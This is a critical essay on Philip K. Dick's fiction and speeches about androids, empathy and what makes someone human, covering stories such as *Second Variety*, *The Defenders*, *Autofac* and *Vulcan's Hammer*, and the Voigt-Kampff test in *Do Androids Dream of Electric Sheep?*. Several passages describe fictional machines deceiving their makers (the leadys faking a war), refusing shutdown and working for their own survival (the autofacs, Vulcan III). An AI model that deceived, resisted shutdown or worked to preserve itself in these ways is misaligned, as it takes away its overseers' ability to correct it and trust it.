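# Philip K. Dick on androids, empathy and what makes someone human

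## The early stories: machines that pass as people, deceive them or cannot be stopped

Philip K. Dick (1928–1982) was an American science fiction writer who returned repeatedly, over some thirty years, to what separates a human being from something that only looks or acts like one. When he was starting out in Berkeley, California, the poets and novelists around him encouraged him to write but not to sell, as he told Boonstra (1982), in *Philip K. Dick's Final Interview, June 1982*. He made his first sale in 1951 with the story *Roog*, which he had cut from eight or nine thousand words to about two thousand on the advice of its buyer, the editor Anthony Boucher, according to an interview with Hodel (1976), in *Hour 25*. By his own count, he published thirty stories in 1953. He turned to novels when the pulp magazine boom ended in the mid-1950s, according to HiLobrow's *Hermenaut* (2011).

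Dick used the word "android" in two senses. In his fiction an android is an artificial being that passes for human. He later described it in an essay as "a thing somehow generated to deceive us in a cruel way" (quoted in Barlow, *Victimized Victimizers*, 1991). In his essays the word also covers a man or woman who has come to act like a machine. Barlow counts six novels and at most ten stories that deal substantially with the artificial kind. In his stories of the 1950s Dick mostly calls such beings robots, but he is already writing about machines that pass for human.

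### Imitation

Dick's *Second Variety* (1953) takes place after six years of war between the Soviet Union and an American-led United Nations force. Most of North America is slag, and the American government has moved to a base on the Moon. The claw, a bladed metal sphere that hunts by body warmth, turned the war in the UN's favor. UN troops are safe from the claws only while wearing a radiation tab on the wrist. Automatic factories deep underground make the claws, and because nobody wants to go near them, the factories also repair and redesign the claws without human help.

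Anyone who sees a metal sphere knows to shoot it, so the factories begin to make machines that look like people. The Wounded Soldier is a big man on a crutch who begs to come into the bunker. David is a small boy with a teddy bear, and one David inside a bunker lets in hundreds more. "Soldiers are suckers for children," says Klaus, one of the survivors on the Soviet side. The American officer Hendricks lets a David come with him on his way to peace talks. The boy has a blank face, will not eat and says he was waiting "to catch things", which Hendricks blames on radiation and a childhood spent in the ruins. He sees that the boy is made of relays and wires only after two soldiers on a ridge open fire.

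Only two soldiers, Klaus and Rudi, and a young woman, Tasso, are left at the Soviet position. They show Hendricks two metal plates, one from a Wounded Soldier stamped I-V and one from a David stamped III-V. They correctly infer that there must be a Second Variety that nobody has recognised. But they also assume, without noticing, that there are no more than three varieties, when the plate marked III proves only that there are at least three.

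Klaus is the first to act on the mistake when he shoots Rudi and declares that "We have all three types identified". He then finds bone and flesh on the floor, which show that Rudi was human. Tasso suggests that Klaus killed Rudi because Rudi had found him out, but Hendricks refuses to allow another killing. The next day Klaus suspects Hendricks, and Tasso remarks that each variety comes from a different factory and that they hardly communicate. Hendricks asks how she knows so much but does not pursue it.

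Hendricks does better at the American bunker. Speaking by radio, he orders his lieutenant up to the surface, but a flat voice tells him to come down. He asks for another man, and the same voice answers under a different name. This test, the only one in the story that works, succeeds because Hendricks knows how his own officers respond to an order.

Davids pour out of the bunker, and Tasso drags the injured Hendricks away during the fighting. When Klaus limps after them, she shoots him, and gears fly out of his chest. "So he was the Second Variety," Hendricks says later. He believes varieties one, two and three are now accounted for, so he assumes Tasso is human, although nobody has checked. He shows her a hidden rocket with a single seat and gives her the signal code for the Moon Base. After she leaves, he finds a plate marked IV-IV in Klaus's wreckage and then sees two more Tassos walking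 across the ash.

The survivors are misled mostly by true information. The plates were genuine and Klaus really was a machine, but each discovery made them more certain of a conclusion that did not follow. David's lack of appetite might have given him away, but Tasso smokes and drinks coffee. The hints that she is a machine are in what she says. She admires the construction of a pistol, says of the bomb she carries that "We designed it", and on leaving compliments Hendricks on what fine things "you people" build.

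Barlow takes Hendricks's "No more killing" as both the proof of his humanity and the cause of his downfall, which seems right, since the machines get in by arousing pity. Fifteen years later, in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*, an empathy test treats the same kind of response as the mark of a human being. Barlow is less reliable on the ending. He describes the varieties as fighting one another, but in the story they advance on Hendricks together. The sign of conflict between them is the bomb on each Tasso's belt, which Hendricks realises one variety must have made to destroy the others. Earlier he had wondered aloud whether the claws were a new species that would replace man, and Rudi had insisted that they were only machines with a job. Hendricks feels a little better at the thought that his successors have also taken up war among themselves.

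Dick later said of *Second Variety* that without knowing who is human "we cannot even be certain of our own selves". In *Impostor* (1953), whose manuscript reached his agents less than five months later, the suspect himself does not know what he is. Earth is at war with invaders from Alpha Centauri. Security officers arrest Spence Olham, a defence worker, because they have learned that a robot carrying a bomb has taken his place and will explode when it speaks a certain phrase. His friend Nelson comes with them and wants to kill him on the spot. Olham remembers his life and is frantic to get back to his wife. He escapes and looks for the crashed enemy ship, expecting to find the robot's remains in it. He finds the body of the real Olham instead and sets off the bomb by saying, "But if that's Olham, then I must be—".

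Olham never lies, but the officers cannot tell from his sincerity whether they have arrested the man or the robot. A robot with a perfect copy of the man's memories would say the same things in its own defence and mean them. Dick wrote the story at the height of McCarthyism, when people accused of disloyalty faced the same problem because an honest denial sounded the same as a false one. Barlow points out that the reader sides with Olham partly because Nelson is the one who behaves coldly. The reader takes Olham for human because he behaves decently, much as Hendricks did with Tasso.

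The bomb confuses the issue, though, because the officers need to destroy Olham to stop him exploding. They would face the same choice if the enemy had hidden the device in a living man. Without the bomb, he would be a being with Olham's memories and attachments who wants to go on living. Whether anyone would then be entitled to kill him is a harder question, and the explosion means Dick doesn't have to answer it. In his note on *Impostor*, Dick calls it his first story about whether he was human or "just programmed to believe I am human", and admits that he had since overused the theme. By 1972, in the speech *The Android and The Human*, he considered the disguised robot obsolete.

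At the start of *The Electric Ant* (1969), Garson Poole, who runs an electronics company, wakes in hospital without one of his hands. The doctors explain that they cannot treat him because he is a robot, an "electric ant". According to Interesting Literature's *A Summary and Analysis of Philip K. Dick's 'The Electric Ant'* (2024), he then opens his chest and finds a "reality tape", a punched strip that runs beneath a scanner and supplies his experience of the world. Things vanish when he covers holes in the tape and appear when he punches new ones. He finally cuts the tape, hoping to perceive everything at once, and this destroys him. His secretary, who has watched him die, then notices that she and the room are beginning to fade.

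If that ending is literal, the secretary was never more real than Poole, even though she was born human. A more cautious reader can hold that the world is real and not take the last page literally, but Poole's discovery still applies to people, because anyone whose experience reaches them through a mechanism can't compare it with the world as it is without one. Olham wanted to know what he was, whereas Poole finds out in the first few minutes, and the knowledge settles very little. Suvin (2022), in *On Philip K. Dick*, holds that after 1956 Dick wrote notable stories only between 1962 and 1965, but *The Electric Ant* is a good reason to extend that period.

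### Machines that keep to a purpose

The claws keep doing what they were built to do long after their designers want them to stop. The machines in *Autofac* (1955) are also hard to stop, though they aren't malicious. During a war, engineers built automatic factories that find their own raw materials, deliver goods and repair themselves. The war is over and the survivors want to make things for themselves, but the deliveries keep coming. When the survivors smash the goods, the factory replaces them. They get a response only when they report that a shipment of milk is "pizzled", a word they have invented. It fits none of the factory's categories of complaint, so a machine comes out to ask what it means. The machine is polite but will not shut anything down.

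The settlers then trick neighbouring factories into competing for scarce metals. This leads to a war in which the factories appear to wipe each other out. But one is still working underground and has begun to shoot out metal seeds that will each grow into a new factory. Dick explained in 1976 that he had imagined fully automated factories developing an instinct for survival like that of living things, and perhaps finding similar solutions. The plot doesn't require the factory to want anything. A factory with orders to keep supplying people must keep existing to carry them out, and an outside observer could not easily tell whether it was following those orders or had a will to live.

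In *Nanny* (1955), child-minding robots fight those of other manufacturers, so parents who have come to rely on one must keep buying stronger models. The manufacturers planned this, but Barlow thinks their intent hardly matters, because in these stories Dick judges a machine by what it does.

The robots in Dick's *The Defenders* (1953) deceive their makers about a nuclear war. For eight years the whole human race has lived in tunnels, making weapons for a war they believe robots called leadys are fighting on the surface. Films and photographs show only ruins. Franks, a security officer, finds that a leady supposedly fresh from the battlefield is not radioactive, the second such case. He leads a party up to the surface over the leadys' polite objections. At dawn they hear a rooster crow and see farmhouses and trees.

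The war stopped as soon as the humans went below. A leady explains that before the robots could go on fighting, they had to work out what the war was for, and they found no purpose except, perhaps, in human needs. It says that a culture that is losing its way turns its hatred outward to avoid tearing itself apart. The leadys judged that this hatred would wear itself out if people believed the war was continuing. They destroy the weapons that come up, keep the cities in repair, and send down photographs of a table-top model of San Francisco in ruins. They cannot harm a human being, and they do not fire back when Franks's soldiers shoot at them. But they have arranged to fuse the shafts shut with heat bombs, which strands the party on the surface with a group of Russians stranded there too.

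Franks does a good deal to justify the leadys. Within minutes of learning that the war is a hoax, he is planning to use the discovery against the Soviets, who he assumes have not made it yet. But millions of people have suffered for the leadys' peace. They have spent eight years living in fear and eating synthetic food, and the wife of one of Franks's companions talks of dying slowly "like vermin in the ground". The leadys never asked for their consent. The happy ending depends on the leadys' theory of history being correct, and nobody below has had the chance to dispute it.

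In a note on another early story, *The Last Of The Masters*, Dick remarked that he would trust a robot and not an android, perhaps because a robot does not try to deceive you about what it is. The leadys meet that standard because they are plainly metal, but they lie about everything else, so a machine that looks like a machine is not necessarily trustworthy. Barlow contrasts them with the claws, which have a single purpose and cannot weigh consequences, and concludes that in both stories the people who built the machines are responsible. That is convincing for the claws but less so for the leadys, who examined their orders and set them aside, and so bear at least some of the responsibility.

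Dick later expanded *The Defenders* into *The Penultimate Truth* (1964), where the leader who urges on the people underground is a manufactured figurehead with human speechwriters. In *The Simulacra* (1964), the president of a future America is a simulacrum, Dick's word for a manufactured copy of a person.

He also wrote about computers that have power over people but do not look human. In *The Great C* (1953), a computer has survived a nuclear war. Each year a tribe sends a young man to ask it three questions, and if it can answer them, it consumes him for fuel. In *Holy Quarrel* (1966), a defence computer prepares to bomb part of California because it has concluded that a gumball seller is the devil.

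The fullest version is *Vulcan's Hammer* (1960), in which a world government lets a computer, Vulcan III, make its policy decisions. The computer depends on information from officials, and the director in charge withholds all news of a growing revolt. This control fails because a machine intelligent enough to govern can also notice that its data are inconsistent, and Vulcan III infers from the gaps that the movement exists. Meanwhile, it has built flying weapons that let it observe the outside world. The secrecy also gives it grounds for treating its keepers as enemies.

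In one exchange that Barlow quotes, somebody asks the director whether he is ashamed to take orders from a machine, and he later retorts that everyone who reads a gauge or rides in a car trusts one. That is a fair reply about ordinary machines such as gauges, which have no interest in what they show. But by this stage Vulcan III and its older predecessor have both acquired an interest in their own survival. Barlow says that they have come alive. If so, Dick is treating life here as self-preservation and suspicion, which are hardly enough to define humanity.

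### Non-humans kinder than humans

Dick had already set out his own definition of a human in *Human Is*, which reached his agents on 2 February 1953, three weeks before *Impostor*, but was not published until 1955. Jill Herrick is married to Lester, a cold and contemptuous scientist who refuses to have her small nephew in the house. Lester travels to the planet Rexor IV and comes home affectionate, fond of cooking and good with the boy. He also talks like a character in an old romance. Jill's brother, a government official, works out that a Rexorian has taken over Lester's body. The authorities can destroy the intruder only if Jill testifies that her husband has changed. She tells the court that he has not, and goes home with the alien.

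In a later note on *Human Is*, Dick called the story his credo. He wrote that being human depends on "how kind you are," not on looks or planet of birth, and that he had not really changed his view since the fifties.

This is appealing as a moral standard, but Dick passes lightly over one of its consequences. Lester was born human but fails the test, and he loses his body and his marriage to a Rexorian who passes it. When Jill spares the Rexorian, she also condemns her husband. Calling Lester inhuman may be a fair reproach, but a court that took the word literally would have a reason to dispose of unkind people.

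It is also hard to tell whether someone is kind. Tasso pulls Hendricks out of the fighting, builds a fire and gives him coffee, which would count as kindness if she were not after his rocket. Kindness therefore depends on motive, which other people cannot see. Jill can judge her new husband only by his behaviour, and a fugitive in a stolen body has every reason to be pleasant at home. Dick wants the reader to trust the husband, and most readers will, but Jill's evidence is no better than Hendricks's was. Olham is an awkward case too, because he loves his wife and is horrified by cruelty, which by the standard of *Human Is* should make him human despite the bomb. Dick's agents had both stories in the same month, so a change of mind cannot explain the conflict between them.

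Kindness is easier to recognise by looking at the person who shows it. Barlow points to a minor character in *Now Wait for Last Year* (1966) who takes guidance systems that have failed inspection, mounts them on little carts and lets them go, because "they deserve it". He considers them alive, and he is no less kind even if he is wrong about that.

People can also become more like machines. In *Progeny* (1954) robots bring up all children, on the theory that parents would make them neurotic. A nine-year-old boy meets his father for the first time and is bothered by the man's smell, which he eventually recognizes as that of the laboratory animals. He and his robot doctor exchange a smile of complete understanding. The boy is human, but he is already close to an android in Dick's later sense, a person who has come to act like a machine.

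*We Can Build You*, which Dick wrote in the early 1960s and published as a book in 1972, contrasts a cold person with a more considerate machine. A small firm that makes pianos and electronic organs builds a simulacrum of Edwin Stanton, Abraham Lincoln's secretary of war, and then one of Lincoln himself. Louis Rosen, a partner in the firm and the narrator, falls in love with Pris, the young woman who helped design them. She is brilliant and pitiless, and Dick labels her "schizoid", his psychiatric term for people who show little feeling. The Lincoln is melancholy, courteous and patient with Louis.

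In *Products of dystopia*, Visagie (2022) contrasts the two relationships but is more interested in the simulacra as merchandise, made for profit and reflecting the society that wants them. This reading fits Sam Barrows, the businessman who hopes to exploit them, and Visagie notes that Dick often depicts such characters as machine-like themselves. Visagie also describes simulacra as more programmed than the androids of the 1968 novel and less capable of acting for themselves, which is hard to reconcile with how the Lincoln argues against Barrows.

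Barrows tells the Lincoln that it is a machine because men made it and own it. The Lincoln answers that Barrows has a maker too, and suggests that what a machine lacks must be a soul. Barrows says that there is no such thing. The Lincoln replies that a machine is then the same as an animal, and an animal the same as a man. Because Barrows has rejected the idea of a soul, he can justify owning the Lincoln only by the fact that it was manufactured, though the argument does not prove that the Lincoln is human. Louis keeps pursuing Pris until he has a breakdown, and as his mind deteriorates the Lincoln shows him more sympathy than she ever does.

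## The empathy test in "Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?"

While researching *The Man in the High Castle* (1962), his novel about a world in which Germany and Japan won the Second World War, Dick read Nazi documents in the library of the University of California at Berkeley. In one, the diary of an SS man stationed in Poland, the writer complained that the cries of starving children kept him awake at night. In a 1981 interview with the film journalist Paul Sammon, Dick traced his interest in telling real human beings from machine-like ones to that complaint. The diarist knew the children were starving, so he had cognitive empathy, the ability to recognise what another being feels, but he lacked affective empathy, the capacity to be moved by it.

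In *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968), Dick imagines a police test for a lack of empathy. The story is set around San Francisco in 1992, after a nuclear war whose dust has killed most of the world's animals. Most survivors have emigrated to Mars and other colonies, where every settler receives an android servant made of living tissue. Some androids kill their owners and escape to Earth, where bounty hunters kill, or "retire", them. Rick Deckard, a bounty hunter who earns a thousand dollars for each android he retires, takes over his senior colleague's list of six after an android shoots the colleague during a test.

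The fugitives are thought to be Nexus-6 androids, the newest type built by the Rosen Association, which are more intelligent than many humans. No intelligence test has caught an android in years. Some androids of an earlier model, the T-14, lived on Earth undetected for up to a year, until a Soviet institute devised a test of empathy. The police settled on empathy because it was a difference they could still find. Deckard has a theory about why androids lack it. He reasons that empathy helps animals that live in groups but would make a predator starve, because it would feel for its prey. He concludes that the android must be a solitary predator. Dick adds that Deckard likes this theory because "it made his job palatable".

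### How the test works

The Voigt-Kampff test uses two instruments. An adhesive disk on the cheek measures blushing, the widening of the capillaries, and a narrow beam of light aimed at the eye records changes of tension in the eye muscles. Deckard explains that these are the body's reactions to moral shock and that people cannot control blushing at will, unlike breathing. He reads out short scenes from social life and judges the reactions by two needles rather than by the spoken answers.

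Most of the scenes in the test contain a dead or suffering animal, often mentioned in passing. Few animals are left, so caring for one has become a religious duty and a mark of status, and people carry a catalogue of current prices in their pockets. Someone brought up in this society should flinch at a calfskin wallet before having time to think. The critic Judith Kerman, quoted in Galvan's *Entering the Posthuman Collective* (1997), remarks that indifference to such scenes would not distinguish androids from modern Americans. She is right, so the test can at best detect people who have not absorbed one society's horror of harming animals.

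Deckard measures both the strength and the speed of the reactions, because an android can learn what is supposed to be shocking. Sims explains in *The Dangers of Individualism and the Human Relationship to Technology* that androids need a fraction of a second to imitate the feeling. But blushing is meant to be involuntary, so an android that blushes late either has some feeling prompted by thought or can fake the reaction after all, and Dick never settles which.

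### The examination of Rachael Rosen

Deckard flies to the Rosen Association's headquarters in Seattle to find out whether the test works on the Nexus-6. His chief, Bryant, plans to include humans among the androids without telling Deckard which are which. Eldon Rosen, the company's head, offers his eighteen-year-old niece, Rachael, as the first subject.

Deckard first asks Rachael to imagine getting a calfskin wallet for her birthday. Both needles swing into the red, and she says she would report the giver to the police. The needles move less when he describes a little boy's butterfly collection and killing jar, although she says she would take the boy to a doctor. When Deckard describes a wasp crawling on her wrist, the needles barely tremble, and she says she would kill it.

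Next he describes a magazine picture of a naked girl, and Rachael asks whether he is testing for androids or for homosexuality. The needles stay still when he adds that her husband likes the picture and that the girl is lying on a bearskin rug. They move only when he says that the husband has hung the picture on his wall, and Deckard concludes that she has missed the dead bear. When he describes a cook dropping a live lobster into boiling water, Rachael calls it depraved, but the needles do not move, so he takes her outrage for a simulation. She objects to a stag's head above a fireplace before he can finish the sentence, but the reading is again low.

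Both needles swing into the red when Deckard asks Rachael to imagine having an abortion after her lover leaves her. She doesn't know what a bullfight poster is, and she reacts little when she learns that the bull always died. The last scene is a banquet in an old film. She reacts swiftly to the guests eating raw oysters but less to the main course, boiled dog stuffed with rice. Deckard tells her that she is an android.

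Deckard relies on the pattern of Rachael's responses, since her response to the wallet or the oysters alone would have made her look human. Her response to the abortion question is harder to interpret, because the needles show that something disturbed her but not what it was. Abortion carries a life sentence, as Rachael points out, so she may be reacting to the danger.

The Rosens reply that Rachael is human and that the test has failed. They say she grew up on a starship and knew Earth only from a tape library and nine adults. The lie is clever because a person who had never lived among people who mourn animals might not have learned to flinch. Deckard believes it. The Rosens now have a recording of his mistake, and they offer him an owl, supposedly a survivor of an extinct species, if he keeps using the test they have apparently discredited.

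Deckard becomes suspicious when Rachael calls the owl "it". He asks to put one more question, strokes his briefcase and remarks that it is made of babies' skin. The needles swing wildly, but only after a slight pause, whereas a human would have reacted at once. Eldon admits that she is an android and that she did not know it, so she was probably not pretending when she protested about the lobster. Eldon also thinks that she guessed the truth when Deckard asked for another question. If he is right, the needles may partly have shown fear. Deckard makes the same slip that made him suspicious of Rachael, switching from "her" to "it" as soon as he decides that she is an android.

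Deckard goes home satisfied without testing the other nine subjects. He has learned that the test can detect one Nexus-6, but not how often it would misidentify a human as an android.

### Cases that strain the test

Bryant had warned Deckard about this. Psychiatrists in Leningrad believe that a small group of patients with "flattening of affect", whom Dick labels schizoid or schizophrenic, would fail the test. Deckard puts the odds at a million to one, since such people would be in institutions. Sims cites the critic Anthony Wolk, who traced the test to the psychiatrist J. S. Kasanin's writings on schizophrenia. Sims also stresses that the danger falls entirely on the patients. A bounty hunter would kill them, and only a bone marrow analysis would reveal the error. Bryant says that anyone who took them for androids would be wrong. So even the police treat empathy as a sign of something else,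 presumably human birth, rather than as what makes someone human.

The police have other ways to identify androids. The marrow analysis is reliable but slow and painful, and the courts do not let the police force it on a living suspect. A rival police department uses the Boneli test, which measures how quickly a subject presses a button after a flash of light or a sound. Unlike these tests, the empathy test seems to justify killing androids, because it detects a moral failing as well as identifying the suspect.

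Luba Luft, an android who sings in Mozart's *The Magic Flute*, defeats the test by talking. When Deckard tells her that an android doesn't care what happens to other androids, she replies that he must be one, since his job is to kill them. She offers to take the test if he takes it first. She asks what a wasp is, then wants the German word, then forgets the question. She supposes the boiled dog in one question is an imitation dog, and when Deckard mentions Currier and Ives prints, she turns to curried rice. He cannot tell whether she is confused or stalling. Finally the disk comes off her cheek, and when he has retrieved it from under the table, she is pointing a laser at him.

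Galvan reads this as a revolt against a form of speech in which Luba is already presumed guilty, so that any proper answer would be a surrender. The scene also shows that the test depends on words, even though the police ignore what a suspect says, because a suspect can't react to a question about a wasp without knowing what a wasp is. When Luba asks indignantly who would want to watch a film about the Bataan Death March, the forced march of American and Filipino prisoners in 1942, the needles swing in all directions. Deckard has no way to score this response, though she may be feeling something about the prisoners.

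Luba has Deckard arrested and taken to a police station that androids secretly run. Its chief, Garland, tells him that the station's bounty hunter, Phil Resch, is an android with false memories. Resch shoots Garland, gets Deckard out and joins his hunt for Luba. They find her at an Edvard Munch exhibition, where Deckard buys her a book containing a picture she admires. In the lift she taunts Resch, who shoots her in the stomach, and Deckard kills her as she screams.

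Deckard now hopes that Resch is an android, since that would explain how readily he kills. But Resch, who keeps a squirrel and combs it every other day, passes the empathy test. Deckard decides that Resch has a defect in his feelings towards androids, which the test does not cover. Resch answers that if people felt for androids as they do for animals, the Nexus-6 would overrun them. Even if he is right, the need for self-defence does not show that androids are unworthy of pity.

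Deckard then attaches the instruments to himself and imagines someone killing an android he has captured. The dials read 2.8 and 3.3. When he imagines a female android instead, they rise to 4.0 and 6, about what a human shows for most of the questions. He concludes that he feels empathy for some androids. Resch tells him it is only sexual attraction. The readings don't rule this out, because they rose when Deckard specified a woman.

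By the end of the day all six androids on the list are dead, and none has completed the test. Deckard never gets the chance to examine the first, Polokov, and shoots the last three without asking any questions, although one of them reminds him that he has to.

Alan Turing's test of 1950 asks a questioner to tell a machine from a person by their written answers. Turing excluded the body so that looks and voice would not count, which leaves the machine in control of everything the questioner sees. In the Voigt-Kampff test, Deckard disregards the answers and watches reactions that the subject supposedly cannot control. A Nexus-6 android would do well at Turing's test, since Luba, who is one, performs in an opera company where nobody suspects her. Failing Turing's test means only that a machine did not convince the questioner, but a suspect who fails Deckard's can be shot. Turing thought that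 a good enough performance would be a reason to say that a machine thinks, whereas the police would respond to an android that passed the Voigt-Kampff test by looking for a better test.

### Mercerism and the spider

Almost everyone on Earth follows a religion called Mercerism. A believer grips the handles of an empathy box and becomes Wilbur Mercer, an old man climbing a barren hill while unseen enemies throw stones at him. The stones leave real cuts on the believer, who also feels the presence of everyone else using a box at that moment. Androids cannot share the experience. Dick had invented Mercerism for "The Little Black Box" (1964), a story in which governments fear it as a threat to their power. In the novel, the United Nations approves of it, and the police credit it with reducing crime.

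Galvan thinks that approval shows the religion's purpose. She argues that the state uses the boxes to keep people apart in separate living rooms while they believe they are united. Deckard does feel abandoned when his wife, Iran, takes hold of the handles. Sims sees the box as a machine that reconnects isolated people with others. This fits John Isidore, who lives alone in an enormous empty apartment building and hears the other believers' voices when he is in pain. The two readings are compatible up to a point, since Iran joins a crowd of strangers by withdrawing from her husband. But Galvan also claims that the government produces Mercer's image, and nobody in the novel establishes who produces it.

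Isidore is a "special", a man whose mind the dust has damaged and whom most people despise. He takes in the last three androids, Pris Stratton and the married couple Roy and Irmgard Baty, and is delighted to have company. When he finds a live spider, a great rarity, he shows it to them. Pris thinks it has more legs than it needs. Irmgard hands her a pair of scissors, and Pris cuts the legs off one at a time to see whether it can walk on four.

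Meanwhile the television host Buster Friendly, who is secretly an android, announces that Mercer is a fraud. The sky above the hill is painted, the stones are rubber, and an old bit-part actor named Al Jarry played Mercer for an employer he never met. This matters, Irmgard says, because without Mercerism androids have only humans' word that humans feel empathy. Roy concludes that empathy is a swindle, then holds a match to the spider to make it walk.

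Irmgard's argument is fair because nobody can directly inspect what another being feels. But Isidore is in front of her, begging the androids to stop, without using an empathy box. He drowns the spider to end its suffering. Irmgard notices that he is upset, becomes upset herself, and offers to pay the spider's catalogue price. Pris explains that the spider is what troubles him. The androids can work out what Isidore feels, much as the diarist knew that the children were hungry. The humans are not faultless either. Isidore is outside setting a spider free a little later when Deckard meets him and tells him that the catalogue price has gone up ten percent.

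Mercer gave Isidore that second spider, with all its legs, when he appeared to him in a vision and admitted that everything in the broadcast was true. He says the androids will not understand why nothing has changed. His believers really did share one another's pain, even though the man on the screen was an actor. This defends their feelings well but Mercer's authority less well. Mercer tells Deckard that killing the androids is wrong but that he must do it anyway, then warns him that Pris is coming up the stairs behind him, so that Deckard can shoot her first.

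### Where the line falls

The spider scene is the best evidence that empathy divides humans from androids. N. Katherine Hayles, whom Galvan quotes, sees Rachael as evidence against this. Rachael sleeps with Deckard because she has found that bounty hunters can no longer kill androids after sleeping with her. He kills the last three anyway, then comes home to find that she has pushed his new goat off the roof. Hayles points out that Rachael must have feelings to do this, whether she acted from jealousy or to avenge her friends.

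That refutes the idea that androids feel nothing, but a creature can have strong feelings and no empathy. Rachael may have been grieving, and she still threw a goat to its death to hurt someone else. Roy Baty is a better counterexample. He cries out in anguish when Deckard shoots Irmgard, which contradicts Deckard's claim that no android cares about another. The androids seem capable of attachment to particular individuals without pity for anyone else. Many people are like that, and Resch, who cares about his pet squirrel, comes close.

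Sims still treats empathy as the essence of humanity but thinks that people endanger their own humanity by enslaving androids without guilt. Galvan goes further and argues that Deckard comes to see himself as part of a community of humans and machines. Her best evidence is the ending. Deckard flees to the desert and finds a toad, a species he believed extinct. He takes it home, where Iran finds a control panel in its belly. He is disappointed, but says that "The electric things have their lives, too." While he sleeps, Iran orders a pound of artificial flies for the toad.

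Deckard shoots three androids after discovering that he can feel for them, which is a problem for Galvan's reading. She answers that he had to be horrified at himself as a murderer before he could give up his old idea of himself. This treats the killings as a stage in his education. It seems simpler to say that he felt empathy and acted against it, for money and because Mercer told him to. If so, empathy does not guarantee decent behaviour, and a test for it cannot show whether someone will behave well.

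### *Blade Runner*

Ridley Scott's film *Blade Runner* (1982) keeps the bounty hunter and the test, which it spells Voight-Kampff, but leaves out Mercerism. Deckard needs more than a hundred questions to identify Rachael, whereas in the novel he tells Resch that six or seven are enough. The film's artificial humans, called replicants, have come to Earth to find their maker and get him to extend their four-year lives. Their leader, Roy Batty, finally saves Deckard from a fatal fall, although Deckard has been trying to kill him. This mercy makes Batty easy to pity. The novel's Batys pose a harder problem, because they are intelligent and afraid of dying but torture a spider out of curiosity.

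An early script by Hampton Fancher infuriated Dick, but he was delighted with David Peoples's rewrite, and when he saw some of the effects footage he recognised the world he had imagined. He also turned down a novelization of the film that would have displaced his own book, although he told Boonstra in their 1982 interview that his agent had estimated it would earn him about $400,000. He died on 2 March 1982, less than four months before the film opened.

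## The speeches and essays: the human being as a way of behaving

In the 1970s Dick set out his views on androids directly, in speeches and essays, and the androids he had in mind were now mostly human beings. He began with *The Android and The Human*, reading a version at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver on 17 February 1972. Two days later he gave it again as guest of honour at a science fiction convention that fewer than a hundred people attended, according to the convention record, *VCON 2 (1972)*. Walsh (1972), in *Canada Gains A Noted Science Fiction Writer*, was already quoting from the speech in a Vancouver newspaper on 21 February, although some later sources date it to March or to December, the month a magazine first printed it.

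### Explaining machines by people

Dick starts from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener founded. Researchers in the field compared people with machines in order to explain people. Grey Walter, for instance, built mechanical turtles that behaved in intricate ways when two of their built-in drives conflicted, which might help explain human neurosis. Dick reverses the comparison, suggesting that machines have become so complicated that people may understand machines best by starting from what they know about themselves.

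This is why Dick considers the disguised robot obsolete. He had always assumed that a robot with decent intentions would have no reason to pass for human. Now he thinks machines resemble people simply because they face similar problems, such as failing parts and loss of power. He would rather write about a robot that is plainly made of metal but bleeds when jostled. He imagines a man who shoots a robot and is surprised to see it weep and bleed. The dying robot shoots back, and smoke rises from the electric pump it had taken for the man's heart.

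Dick calls such machines "actually human already", but he denies that they have intent as people do. He says it would be paranoia to credit them with motives. A pistol exists to fire a slug that will injure or kill, but it does not want to hurt anyone. This makes his proposal narrower than it seemed, because much of what people know about themselves at first hand is what they want and fear. Without motives, the comparison covers little more than breakdowns and conflicting drives, which the example of Walter's turtles already covered.

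Dick immediately weakens this distinction. He recalls Spinoza's idea that a falling stone, if it could reason, would believe it wanted to fall. People may be in the same position, since many of their drives come from an unconscious they do not control. If so, the experience of wanting something does not separate a person from a stone as sharply as Dick needs. He looks for the difference in behaviour instead.

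### Becoming an android

According to Dick, a person becomes an android by becoming a means to someone else's end. He calls this the greatest evil imaginable, even when the end is good, and he thinks the result is the same whether people submit or others manipulate them without their knowledge. He mainly blames governments. In *Reconfiguring the Android in "The Electric Ant" by Philip K. Dick*, Ibrahim and Alizadeh Tabrizi (2021) mainly blame capitalism. Their reading fits the 1978 essay on manufactured realities better than this speech.

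The language of means and ends recalls Immanuel Kant, who held that treating a person merely as a means is wrong because the victim remains a person throughout. Dick, by contrast, says that the victim's soul is "no longer there or at least no longer active", so in his view the people whom a government manipulates lose their humanity as well as their freedom. It would be fairer to say that the government treats them like machines. "No longer active" suggests that they might recover, but Dick says elsewhere in the speech that someone made into an android will most likely never be human again.

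Using people in this way requires them to be obedient and, above all, predictable. A torch that lights up only now and then is no good, and an android has to perform on cue. Dick hopes that Californian teenagers will not perform on cue. He describes a boy who disconnects his car speaker in the middle of an official broadcast about the Vietnam War. The boy does this to fit better speakers, not to protest, and has not noticed what the voice is saying.

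Dick even prefers a teenager who smuggles four friends into a drive-in cinema to protesters who sit down in front of troop trains, because he sees organised protest as one more group using force against another. This is strange for someone worried about people becoming instruments, since the protesters have thought about what the state wants from them and refused, while the teenager has only avoided paying for some tickets.

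### The pigeon, the phone freaks and the Coca-Cola

Dick suggests that perhaps the essence of the android mind is that it cannot make exceptions. It keeps repeating a response that has stopped working. His example is a pigeon that someone once tried out as a quality inspector on an assembly line. The pigeon could detect smaller faults than a human inspector could, and it could work for eighteen hours without tiring. When it saw a bad part, it pecked a button that rejected the part and dropped a grain of corn. When the corn ran out, the pigeon kept rejecting bad parts, and in the end someone had to remove it from its perch by force.

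Dick says he would have cheated in the pigeon's place. A pigeon that eats only when it finds a fault will starve if the factory makes no mistakes, so after a few days it ought to reject a good part and take the corn. He thinks an android would starve rather than do this. A human being, he adds, would occasionally reject a good part just out of boredom.

The hungry cheat, unlike the bored inspector, has a reason for what it does, because following the rule would kill it. The inspector's decisions have nothing to do with the parts, and a loose wire would produce the same results. If random rejections were enough, an engineer could make a machine more human by adding a random number generator. Dick has also chosen a harmless mistake, since rejecting a good part costs the factory only a little money. A bored inspector who let a bad part through might get somebody killed.

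Dick gives a better account when he turns to suffering. An android in trouble repeats one gesture, like an insect raising its wings over and over, while a creature that is becoming human tries another response each time one fails. The criterion is that people change what they do because of what has happened to them, and Dick insists he does not mean that suffering is good for them. This criterion is much stronger than randomness, although plenty of animals would meet it.

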